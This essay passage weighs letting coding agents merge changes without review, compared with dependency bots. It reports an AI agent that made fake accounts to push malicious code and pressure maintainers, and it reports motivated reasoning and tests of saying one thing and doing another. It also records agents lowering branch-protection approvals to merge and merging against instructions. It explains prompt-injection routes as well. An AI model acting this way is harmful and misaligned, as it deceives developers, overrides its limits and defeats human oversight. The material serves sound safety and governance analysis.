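The gap between coding agents and dependency bots narrows if one counts the code a change brings in as well as the lines it edits. Moving a package from 2.3.4 to 2.3.5 is a one-line edit that can bring in thousands of lines from people the project has never dealt with. Anyone reviewing an update to the compromised event-stream 3.3.6 would have seen a new patch number and nothing alarming. With an agent's 40-line bug fix, the reviewer can at least read the new code in the diff. A project that auto-merges every patch update probably takes in far more unread code than one that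 lets an agent correct its documentation, and advocates can reasonably ask why the agent should cause more worry.

One difference is that a dependency bot proposes a release that the package's other users also receive. Their tests, the registry's scanners and outside security researchers may each find a fault in it, and a cooldown gives them time to do so. A coding agent writes its change for one project, so nobody else has run the code and it can't have a compatibility score. Delaying the change for three days would help only if someone on the project reviewed it during that time.

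This protection is weaker for little-used packages and can fail for popular ones, as when the malicious code in flatmap-stream went unnoticed for 46 days. Still, a bot's unreviewed merges are tolerable in large part because of the work other people do on the same code, and an agent's change gets none of that work.

### What an agent does when it is stuck

A dependency bot has no goal beyond its update, whereas developers use coding agents largely because the agents try another approach when the first one fails. In July 2026, some agents went much further in trying other approaches than the people running them expected.

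The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured in 122 runs how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between July 25 and 28. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives the figure of nine in 43 for Mythos 5.

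In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried approaches within the rules and failed. It then found that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the agent searched for a project that the machine might download software from and chose one whose developers had no link to the test. The agent sent that project a pull request containing malicious code.

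An outside developer grew suspicious of code the agent had uploaded, opened it in an isolated environment, and warned the maintainers. Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and used a second fake identity to vouch for the change, much as unknown accounts had pressed xz's maintainer to promote Jia Tan. A maintainer refused to approve the change. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It ended when the agent used up its budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes, while still pressing the maintainers to accept.

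The conditions were unusual. AISI wanted to know the most the models could do, so it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which normally block dangerous hacking. It had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people. In a number of runs, including this one, the instructions also wrongly ruled out the intended solution, leaving the agent little or no chance of succeeding honestly. But agents overstepped even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

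AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and its investigations found no resulting harm. It saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also unsure how well the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI had left internet access open to the agents, so none of them broke out of the test environment.

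Mythos 5 had no permission to merge, so it had to persuade someone who did, and the attack stopped when that person refused. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have prevented success. An agent allowed to merge without review would not have needed anyone's approval.

Advocates can object that this was a hacking test, and most coding tasks, such as fixing a misleading error message, do give a project's own agent no obvious reason to attack anyone. But ordinary work also puts obstacles in an agent's way, like a failing test or a reviewer who wants changes. Anthropic describes a case that was not a test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected a pull request from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack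 on the maintainer, which Anthropic regards as an attempt to force the maintainer to reconsider.

Serious cases seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four others, all from security tests. Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration then connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training and found nothing else as severe. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed even signs of internet access, however, so dividing four by 481 million would greatly understate the risk.

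The AISI incident also exposes a weakness in track records. In the worst run, Mythos 5 went wrong only after the permitted approaches had failed. A project that gives its agent tasks the agent can complete will build up a long, clean record with very few cases where the permitted approaches failed.

### The same starting point, different results

Maintainers can read a dependency bot's settings and know almost exactly what they have agreed to. Given the same release and the same settings, the bot will open the same pull request. It is much harder to predict whether the new version will work, but that uncertainty comes from the package.

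An agent can act differently each time it starts from the same position. Anthropic showed this by replaying the transcript of the GitHub attack many times without real internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. When Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into the model's earlier reasoning, that share fell to 13%.

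Reminders helped far less once the attack was under way. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays that started mid-attack or later, and in 5% when the transcript was edited to show that it was dealing with real developers. According to *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026), Anthropic suspects a cause it calls "momentum". On a long task, an agent periodically condenses its history into notes. The model may treat these notes and its own past actions as signs that somebody has already approved what it is doing.

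*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment by AISI. The researchers took Mythos 5's notes from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer. With about four additions, the model when asked answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it gave that answer even more often, but in the simulation it attacked in every sample. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

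Questioning an agent about the rules is therefore a poor way to learn whether it will follow them. A maintainer who promotes a person gets some reassurance from a sensible conversation about what the new role allows. Mythos 5 could have passed such an interview and then done what it had just called harmful. Most of the other models Järviniemi and colleagues tested also showed, to some degree, a gap between what they said and what they did, although for some it depended on how the researchers worded the question.

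Mythos 5 often justified its actions by deciding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the agent continue, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too heavily, but they don't have enough information about Mythos 5's training to be sure.

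Both sets of replays are limited because they used simulators in place of the internet and relied on AI classifiers for much of the sorting. People are also inconsistent, but nobody can rerun a maintainer's decision 100 times to see how often it would change. An agent's variability matters less on tasks where a program can check the result completely, such as reformatting code.

### Whether newer models are safer

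An advocate could accept all this about Mythos 5 and reply that Anthropic has since replaced it. Bot Mutiny reports that newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target. They also examined the models' reasoning in the runs without such an attempt.

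| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
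| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the later models behave better or just recognise tests better. A coding agent working on a real project would have less reason to suspect a test, so the project's maintainers can't count on the lower figure.

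In contrast, the rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly held back when it met or expected practical difficulties, which a more capable successor might overcome. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the simulator's responses were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed the targets were real. Even so, a project that moved its agent from one OpenAI model to the next could not assume that the change made the agent safer, and the agent's track record would not show if it had become less safe.

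No dependency bot poses this problem. A new version of Renovate may contain bugs, but its developers can read the code to see which kinds of change it can make.

### Text that can steer an agent

Outsiders can influence a bot as well. A malicious publisher can release a new version of a package and make Dependabot open pull requests in thousands of projects at once. If those projects auto-merge patches, the publisher has in effect merged a change into all of them. But the publisher can reach only projects that already use the package, and can only offer them a new version of it. The publisher can't make Dependabot do something else, such as delete a test, by writing instructions in the release notes.

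A coding agent has to work out what to do from bug reports, comments, documentation and other people's code, any of which may contain a prompt injection. On a public project, almost anyone can open a bug report, so someone can try to steer the agent without permission or any previous involvement in the project.

AISI found that during the July incident, Mythos 5 planted malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to pick them up. It also sent messages meant to persuade real people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI reports no sign that these attempts worked. But in a related case, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found the instructions and used them.

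The messages helped the later agents with a task they already had, so the agents were not exactly victims. But they acted on directions from an unverified author on a public website, and an attacker could make harmful instructions look just as helpful.

Permission to merge makes a successful prompt injection much more serious. When an agent can only propose changes, the result is a bad pull request, which a reviewer may catch. But if it can merge without review, any stranger who can steer it through the text it reads can put code into the project.

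Models may be getting better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test listed, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

A low success rate helps less than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

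1 − 0.999^n

For 1,000 attempts, that comes to about 63%. A maintainer would surely notice 1,000 strange bug reports in one project, but an attacker who doesn't mind which project they compromise could send one to each of 1,000 projects.

Text can manipulate people too, but the emails that worked on xz's maintainer might not have worked on someone else. Copies of one model are more alike than two maintainers are, so wording that manipulates an agent in one project is more likely to work in another project that uses the same model.

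A project can also give a bot this weakness without meaning to. ZenBusiness, for example, lets a tool built on a language model decide which of Dependabot's updates to merge. If such a tool reads a package's release notes before deciding, the package's publisher can put instructions to the tool in those notes.

### One model in many projects

Working in many projects at once does little to distinguish coding agents from dependency bots. Dependabot is also a single program used in many projects, and a serious fault in it or a break-in at GitHub could affect all its users. The advocates are right that the software world already accepts this kind of concentrated risk.

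A coding agent's faults would vary more from project to project than a dependency bot's. If Dependabot began to write version numbers incorrectly, it would make much the same mistake everywhere, and projects could recognise it from the first few reports. An agent that mishandled password checks would write different code in each project, so maintainers might treat each fault as a local bug for a long time before anyone connected them.

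Mythos 5's results suggest that a model carries such tendencies from one project to another. It tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples across 100 varied scenarios, so the behaviour did not depend on the one project it found in July. These scenarios were all hacking challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of work. But if something similar holds for coding, one untested situation could cause the model to misbehave in every project where it arises.

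Having a single supplier also helps. When Anthropic corrects a fault in a model, every project that moves to the new version benefits, whereas nobody can update thousands of human contributors at once. But the correction applies only to what the agent writes from then on. A registry can withdraw a bad package release, and projects can return to the previous version, but faulty code that an agent has already merged has no common version number across projects, so each project has to find and repair its own.

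## Limiting unreviewed merges to certain kinds of change

A project that can't predict what an agent will do can still restrict what the agent may merge. The advocates' fourth premise relies partly on such limits to contain the remaining risk, and bots in several large projects already merge or approve changes within similar limits. Those bots mostly work within limits that a program can check, but the limits people propose for agents more often depend on judging that a change is harmless, which is much harder to get right.

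### What a limit can restrict

A project can limit unreviewed merges by the files a change touches, the type of change, its size, how easily the project can undo it, or the number of steps between the merge and somebody running the code. Rules often combine several of these criteria.

| Limit on | Example | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Only translation files | Which files the change touches |
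| Type of change | Only a newer version of a package already in use | That nothing else in the file differs |
| Size | Fewer than 100 files | The count |
| Reversibility | Only changes the project can undo within minutes | That the previous version still runs, but not what harm the new one did |
| Distance from users | Only internal tools | Which product the files belong to, if the project keeps its products apart |

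A program can confirm that an update changes only a version number by comparing the file before and after and rejecting any other difference. The result is the same every time, and the wording of the pull request cannot affect it. There is no such test for whether a change is low risk, because someone has to work out what the code does.

Some limits can't be checked automatically in every case. To allow only the "safe refactors" that ashtom proposes, a project would have to establish that each rewrite is safe, and no program can do that for all code.

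### Bots that merge what they can check

The programming language Julia keeps its main package list, General, in a repository. When someone wants to add a package or a new version, a tool named Registrator opens a pull request there, and a bot called AutoMerge merges it if it meets published conditions. Most registrations happen this way, according to a forum post in *Revoking packages*.

JuliaRegistries' *Automatic merging guidelines* sets out the conditions for merging automatically. A new version's number must follow on from earlier ones, so 1.3.0 can't come straight after 1.1.0. The package needs an approved open-source licence and limits on which versions of its dependencies it accepts, and it must install and load without an error. A new package's name must also differ enough from every existing name to avoid confusion. If a pull request fails any of these checks, its author can correct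 it or wait for a person to review and merge it.

AutoMerge's conditions cover only the registry entry, not what the code does. According to Julia's *General*, nobody reviews the packages, and users are responsible for checking what they install. In 2024, AutoMerge waited three days before adding a new package, to give people time to object, but only 15 minutes before adding a new version of an existing one. A comment on the pull request stops the merge unless the commenter marks it as non-blocking, though few people will notice a problem within 15 minutes. A malicious version with the right version number and a valid licence would probably be merged.

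Conda-forge, a community collection of ready-built packages, has a bot that updates each package's build instructions. When a package's developers release a new version, the bot opens a pull request that changes at least the version number, the download address and the checksum (a short code used to check whether a file has changed). Conda-forge's *The feedstock* says that maintainers often have to make other changes themselves, such as to dependencies or build scripts. Maintainers can set the bot to propose dependency changes too, but conda-forge's *Maintaining packages* recommends reviewing those.

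Maintainers can also switch on automatic merging for a package. According to conda-forge's *Infrastructure*, a pull request then merges if it comes from the bot, has a certain tag in its title and passes all its checks. conda-forge also describes a setting that restricts automatic merging to new versions or to "migrations", in which the bot makes a similar change to many packages, such as rebuilding them for a new version of a shared library.

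This rule depends on who opened the pull request and doesn't check its contents against a list of permitted edits. Conda-forge suggests that maintainers who edit one of the bot's pull requests remove the tag, presumably because the edited version could otherwise merge automatically. The actual limit on the bot's changes is its code, which anyone can read. That limit is reasonable for version updates but weaker for migrations, which can make "almost arbitrary recipe changes". A coding agent has no such readable limit, so a rule like this would do little to restrict it.

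Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, normally requires a second person to review each change. Its *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* allows a bot called Rubber Stamper to take that person's place if a program can prove the change benign. According to Google's *Rubber-Stamper* (2025), the changes that qualify are those to files listed as harmless, such as translations, and exact reversals or copies of changes the project has already merged. Developers who want to add a file to the list have to ask the security team.

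Before approving a reversal, the bot checks that it exactly undoes the earlier change, that the earlier change is recent (seven days by default), and that no file involved is on a list of files that always need human review. If the author then edits the pull request, the approval lapses. Chromium's *Code Reviews* requires another programmer's approval for every other change, including changes to documentation. Chromium's leaders decided that the improvement in documentation was worth the time lost to review.

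An exact reversal can still do harm, because undoing a security fix brings the flaw back. Chromium also requires approval from an owner, a person qualified to review changes to that part of the code, and the bot never gives this second approval. If it gave both, one person could quietly remove a security fix. The developers briefly allowed something close to this on December 1, 2020, when a change titled *Add Bot-Commit, Owners-Override label* (2020) gave the bot a way around the owner requirement. Two weeks later, *Remove Owners-Override label due to security hole* (2020) removed it.

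Rubber Stamper replaces the second reviewer, but an owner must still write or approve the change unless someone with special authority waives that requirement. Under Chromium's rule, an agent could not merge even a translation without a person taking responsibility for it.

### Vercel lets a model judge the risk

Vercel's rule for its own code depends mainly on judgement. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an experiment in the repository that holds the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week, and people used to approve every one. Pull requests took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review, and reviewers approved over half of them without commenting.

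A language model, Google's Gemini, now reads each change along with its title and description, and labels it high or low risk. A person must still approve high-risk changes, which cover authentication (checking who a user is), payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. Vercel's agent approves low-risk changes, which cover visual changes, tests, documentation, refactors and features that are switched off.

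The model has to quote lines from the change before it labels it, so that it relies on the code rather than the title. Two fixed rules override the model's label: a change to 100 or more files is always high risk, and a change to certain protected files always needs a person's approval. First-time contributors and other untrusted authors never get automatic approval.

Vercel introduced the system in stages. At first the labels had no effect, and staff spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions. Engineers then saw the labels and could dispute them. A low-risk label removed the need for a person's approval only in the last stage. The company decided beforehand to stop if reverts or rollbacks (returning the live site to an earlier version) exceeded three times their usual rate, or if staff turned against the experiment.

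Vercel reports that 58% of pull requests now merge without a human reviewer and that the average time to merge has fallen to 10.9 hours. It reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. Rollbacks fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9, and Vercel traced none of them to an automatically approved change. One rollback involved an incident, caused by a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had labelled that change high risk, and a person had approved it. Reviewers also reached large high-risk changes in 9 hours instead of 24.7.

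Vercel, which sells AI tools to developers, reported these figures about its own repository. They are still good evidence that its routine changes seldom went wrong badly enough for anyone to revert them, but weaker evidence of what review contributed. Engineers could request a review of a low-risk change, and did so for 43% of them. The 513 reviewed changes are also 43% of the total, so the engineers seem to have chosen the comparison group themselves, perhaps picking changes they were less sure about. With only two reverts across both groups, a modest difference between them wouldn't have shown up. Counting reverts also misses faulty changes that someone later repaired.

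The model's mistakes are more worrying. It labelled 92% of security changes high risk and the other 8% low risk. Some of that 8% may have been harmless, and Vercel says it tuned the model to err towards high risk. But the model defaults to low risk when it finds no evidence of danger in the code, and a careful attacker would try not to leave any.

To protect the model against prompt injection, Vercel allows it to return only two labels, gives it no tools, and uses software to remove invisible characters that could hide instructions. The company considers the worst result of a successful attack to be "one low-risk PR getting auto-approved". That is too optimistic, because an attacker would be trying to get a dangerous change labelled low risk.

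The experiment is also only indirect evidence about agents. Even if AI wrote much of the code, Vercel's engineers submitted the changes and could ask for reviews, so an employee normally knew about each change and could answer for it. An agent working alone would have neither that employee nor a reviewer. If a high-risk label blocked its change, the agent might also keep rewriting the change until it was labeled low-risk.

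Open-source projects seem to make fewer distinctions among agents' changes. Repositories in the AIDev collection of agents' pull requests tended to auto-merge either all of their agents' pull requests or none, and the more mature repositories leaned towards none. The auto-merged changes were smaller and more focused, and maintainers were wary of those that deleted existing code. So the type of change matters to maintainers, but most seem to decide first whether to trust agents at all.

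### Tests at very high volume

Anthropic averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and reported over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart as reaching about 17,000 in early September and peaking at 30,401 on September 9, so the September figure may be a peak rather than an average. Reading 30,000 changes at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or a full day's work for more than 300 people. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, estimates that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges and describes it as the primary reviewer too.

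When people read less of the code, more depends on the tests and on when they run. Many companies run end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole system, overnight or before a release, but the energy company Base Power moved its own to before the merge. Its aim, according to *Merge, Don’t Queue*, is for a change to get in by "surviving a well-designed test workload". A company can also merge first and test before the change goes live. The main code may then be faulty for a while, but users are safe as long as a failed test stops the change from reaching them.

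Running enough tests is hard at this volume. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automated jobs rose 25-fold in six months. The company patched its test-selection service three times before finding a lasting solution. A merge rule that requires passing tests depends on that selection, because a faulty change can pass if the service leaves out the test that would have caught it.

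### Harmful changes that fit the limits

Adding a dependency can take a single line, so a limit on the size of unreviewed changes would not catch it. Such a limit would have let through the dependency used in the event-stream attack. It would be better, and easy, to have a program detect any package that is new to the project and send the change to a person for review.

The rule also has to cover indirect dependencies. A guide from the University of Cambridge shows how to auto-merge only changes that refresh a lock file. Even a refresh can bring in a package the project has never used, if one of its existing dependencies has begun to require it. The program should therefore compare the complete lists of packages before and after the change.

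Unreviewed changes to test files can do harm even though users don't normally run those files. If an agent weakens a test, every later change becomes easier to merge, and in xz, test files concealed most of the backdoor. Both Bob and Vercel include tests among the changes that can merge without a person. A project could let an agent add new, readable test files unreviewed and require a person to review any edit or deletion of an existing one. A program can check whether a change meets those conditions, but not whether a new test is any good. New tests also still run on the project's machines, where they should have no access to passwords or publishing tokens.

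Documentation is harder, because coding agents read it. If someone adds a sentence telling agents to skip a security check, a rule based on file types will treat it as ordinary text. Vercel's model labelled 0.4% of documentation changes high risk. Bob is not allowed to merge changes to its own instructions. Other projects can exclude their agents' instruction files by name, but they can't exclude every page that an agent might read. Chromium requires a person to review documentation, which would give some protection, though the project adopted the rule to improve quality.

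A limit on individual changes also misses harm that builds up over several changes. An agent could split a 300-file change into four of 75 files, and none would reach Vercel's threshold of 100. It could do this without meaning to avoid review, since small pull requests are easier to handle. Or one change might add a feature that is switched off, which Vercel counts as low risk, and a later change might alter a setting the feature relies on. Each might look harmless alone, but together they might expose private data once someone switches the feature on.

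Someone who knew the whole program might notice, but there may be no such person. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that the company says nobody keeps a complete mental model of it.

One remedy is to limit the total number of lines that agents can merge unreviewed in each part of the code. After, say, 500 lines, a project could block further unreviewed merges there until a person has read the combined result. A program can enforce the limit, but someone still has to do the reading, and the right number would depend on the project.

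### Undoing a merge

Vercel can take a bad change off its website by restoring the previous version. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, reports that AI has caused no spectacular failure in its own systems. It credits precautions such as feature flags (switches that turn a feature off without a new release), releases in scheduled batches, and barriers between components. Outages still happen, but they do less damage.

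Restoring the old code does not undo harm the new code has already done, such as leaking a password or sending a payment to the wrong account. Vercel's high-risk list includes payments, security and data integrity, so the company has people review most changes whose damage a rollback would not repair. A rollback also requires somebody to notice the problem, which is more likely with a broken page than with a hidden backdoor.

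A library's users install each release on their own machines, where the project can't remove it. Conda-forge doesn't let anyone edit or delete a published package. Maintainers can have a faulty one marked as broken, which removes it from the main channel but not from computers that already have it. At Julia's registry, maintainers can "yank" a very bad version so the package manager stops choosing it, but a program whose records list that exact version will still install it. The registry's policy is to delete versions containing malicious code completely, though this had never happened as of April 2024.

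An unreviewed merge can therefore be easy to undo at one project and permanent at another. At conda-forge, merging an update normally leads straight to publishing the package, so there is little time to reverse the decision. A library that publishes releases separately can revert a merge any time before the next release. But whoever decides when to publish may have a month of unread changes to check, and checking them properly could take as long as reviewing the pull requests would have.

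## Proving who wrote and who approved a change

Conda-forge's rule for automatic merging depends partly on which account opened the pull request. Any project that gives an agent more freedom than a stranger must likewise be able to tell the agent's changes from everyone else's. The advocates' fourth premise relies on attestations for this. Signatures and attestations can be good evidence of which account or machine performed a step, and on which version of the code, but they can't show whether a person decided to take that step or whether that person meant well.

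### Commits in Dependabot's name

Git, the program most projects use to track their code, records changes as commits. Whoever makes a commit can enter any name and email address as its author. In July 2023, attackers added malicious commits under Dependabot's name to hundreds of GitHub repositories, as Checkmarx's *Surprise* describes. The code stole the projects' stored passwords and tokens, as well as passwords that visitors typed into web forms.

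The attackers got their permissions by stealing developers' access tokens, not from the false name. The name helped them avoid scrutiny because many developers don't check what Dependabot has changed, according to the security company Checkmarx, which first noticed the commits 16 days after the attack began. Genuine Dependabot commits have a square picture and a "Bot" label that the attackers could not copy, according to ITPro's *Hackers are spoofing themselves as GitHub's Dependabot to steal user passwords*, but a developer had to know to look for them.

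Software can make the same mistake. *CVE-2022-29220 Detail*, a 2022 entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, describes a tool that automatically approved and merged Dependabot's pull requests. Before version 3.2.0, the tool checked for Dependabot's name but did not verify that Dependabot had signed the commits. Another component of the project's automation with enough permission could have added its own commit to a genuine Dependabot pull request, and the tool would have merged that commit too. Maintainers probably couldn't have traced it afterwards. NVD describes the attack as theoretical and mentions no victims.

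Attackers now use other names too. In June 2026, the programmer Florescu (2026) found the same malicious commit in five repositories. Someone had added it to all five within 49 seconds, under the name of GitHub's automation. The same month, the IronWorm malware compromised 37 npm packages and labelled its commits "claude", according to getcommit.dev. In a project where Claude commits code every day, that name may attract as little attention as Dependabot's did.

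### Signatures and machine accounts

A signed commit is harder to forge. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the exact contents of the commit to produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. If someone alters the commit or its author's name, the check fails. GitHub puts a green "Verified" label on commits that pass. The commits in Florescu's repositories had no signature, which showed that GitHub's automation had not made them.

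People easily overlook a missing label, and ITPro reports that GitHub does not flag unverified commits prominently. A merge rule can require a valid signature, so people don't have to check for the label themselves.

A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key. Checkmarx notes that developers keep keys and tokens on their own machines, where malicious software can steal them. A coding agent running on a developer's machine may also be able to use them, and its commits would then have the developer's valid signature. A project can avoid this by giving the agent a machine identity, which is an account and keys of its own. Copilot and Devin already have their own accounts.

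Attestations apply the same kind of signature to other steps, such as a review, a test run or a package build. The table compares them with signed commits and the ordinary approvals that GitHub records.

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it records | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commit | The holder of the key | The exact change and the key | Whether the key's owner wrote or read the change |
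| GitHub approval | GitHub | The account, the version and the time | Whether a person decided |
| Source attestation | The code-hosting platform | Who changed the code, when, and which rules applied | Whether the reviewers looked carefully |
| Build attestation | The system that built the package | The source code and the process used | Whether the source code is safe |

Attestations could also make an agent's track record more useful. If each change came with a signed record of the agent, model version and instructions behind it, a project could separate the results by model. The Linux kernel's old credit line allowed this only while it named the model. The signed record would have to come from the system that runs the agent, because if the agent wrote it, the project would be trusting the agent's description of itself.

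### Who decided at Bashi AI

A small company's records show how much an approval can leave out. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied all 786 pull requests that Bashi AI merged into its product's repository between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Bashi AI is a London startup that makes credit-analysis software for lenders. Manji, its technical lead, directed many Claude Code sessions at once and worked with two engineers who also used agents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor checks how a company protects client data. It planned to use the repository's records as evidence that a second person had approved each change.

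Explicit markers show that agents had a part in at least 229 of the pull requests. Manji attributed another 428 to agents because they came from the lead's account, and agents opened nearly all of that account's pull requests. Saved transcripts should have covered the opening of 342 of these, and they showed an agent opening 330.

None of the agents had its own GitHub account. One of Manji's sessions reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals through Manji's account, usually with a script that first confirmed that the tests had passed. Manji made some of the approval decisions and left others to the session, but nobody recorded who had made each one.

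Manji tested each merge against two conditions:

1. Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact version that was merged, and had not since changed its verdict or had the approval dismissed.
2. The latest run of the required test on that same version had started and finished before the merge, and had passed.

The calculation uses GitHub's stored records and does not assume that branch protection was working, so it can find merges that protection missed. It needs only about a thousand requests to GitHub for all 786 pull requests, and a team could easily run it on a schedule. These are the results without the 63 pull requests from a dependency bot:

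| Period | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from October 3, into the main code | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from October 3, elsewhere | 10 | 4 |

During setup, administrators could merge without an approval, and most merges had none. From October 3, all 263 merges into the main code met both conditions, but 71 of them (27%) had only approvals that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change also showed signs of an agent's work. GitHub therefore showed one person checking another's work, although an agent had helped write the change and an agent had submitted the approval. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes were in the live product.

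Manji concludes that nobody can now establish who decided to make 71 of the merges, not that no human did. The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but agents may have been involved in those too. One engineer used agents to draft reviews, and Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

Manji's account could also change the branch protection rules. On September 29, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the old number ten seconds later. Every change to branch protection that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session, though the transcripts would not show changes a person made on GitHub's website. On October 1, a merge script read the wrong status and wrongly recorded that four changes had passed their tests.

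Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents. In August, a session that was supposed only to research and report merged two pull requests. No technical control enforced 35 of the 45 standing corrections that Manji's team later wrote for its agents.

On October 14, when the rules were fully in force for the main code, an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds into working branches that the rules did not cover. For six of them, the approval applied to an earlier version and the tests on the new version had not started. As the company intended, the combined change still needed a new approval and a passing test to enter the main code. But an auditor reading the history would see seven merges by the technical lead.

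The study covers one repository and three people, and its enforced period lasted two weeks. Its author directed the agents, could override the rules and chose which incidents to record, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The figure of 71 is still fairly reliable, because it reflects badly on the author's process and the transcripts contain the command for each approval. But it doesn't measure how common the problem is elsewhere, and any company whose agents use employees' accounts could have the same problem without knowing.

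### Making an approval mean a person

Manji's main remedy is to give agents their own accounts and count only people's approvals. Separate accounts aren't enough on their own, because on GitHub an agent with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Manji suggests listing only people in the file that names a project's code owners, and requiring one of them to approve each change. Agents could still comment, merge approved changes and submit reviews that don't count. Only people could change branch protection.

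A project could also record who made each decision. This record is useful only if the agent can't create it, so the approval has to come through an account or device that no agent can use. TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, a tool that writes code, runs the agreed tests and produces a signed attestation of how it made the change. Projects can require several people to approve the result, and their approvals become part of the evidence. But if an agent has those people's credentials, the attestation could include approvals they never gave.

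Manji's list also includes simpler steps. Someone other than the last person to edit a change should approve its latest version. Teams should log every change to the protection rules and make their merge scripts read the result of the specific required test. Reviewers whose approval depends on a condition should request changes instead of approving. A Bashi AI engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure, but GitHub counted these as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix.

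During the study, Bashi AI implemented only one of the checklist's eight items, the one about reading the specific test result. Three days after the study ended, its agents were still using Manji's account. Manji's remedies would also slow the company somewhat, since each of those 71 merges would have had to wait for one of three busy people.

### What the standards ask for

Two public standards require human approval at their highest levels. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers how projects produce software, and its rules for source code, set out in *Source*, have four levels. Level 1 requires version control. At level 2, the code-hosting platform must preserve the history of changes and issue attestations about how each version came about. At level 3, it must enforce the project's own rules continuously. Level 4 requires at least two "trusted persons" to agree to every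 change before it enters a protected branch.

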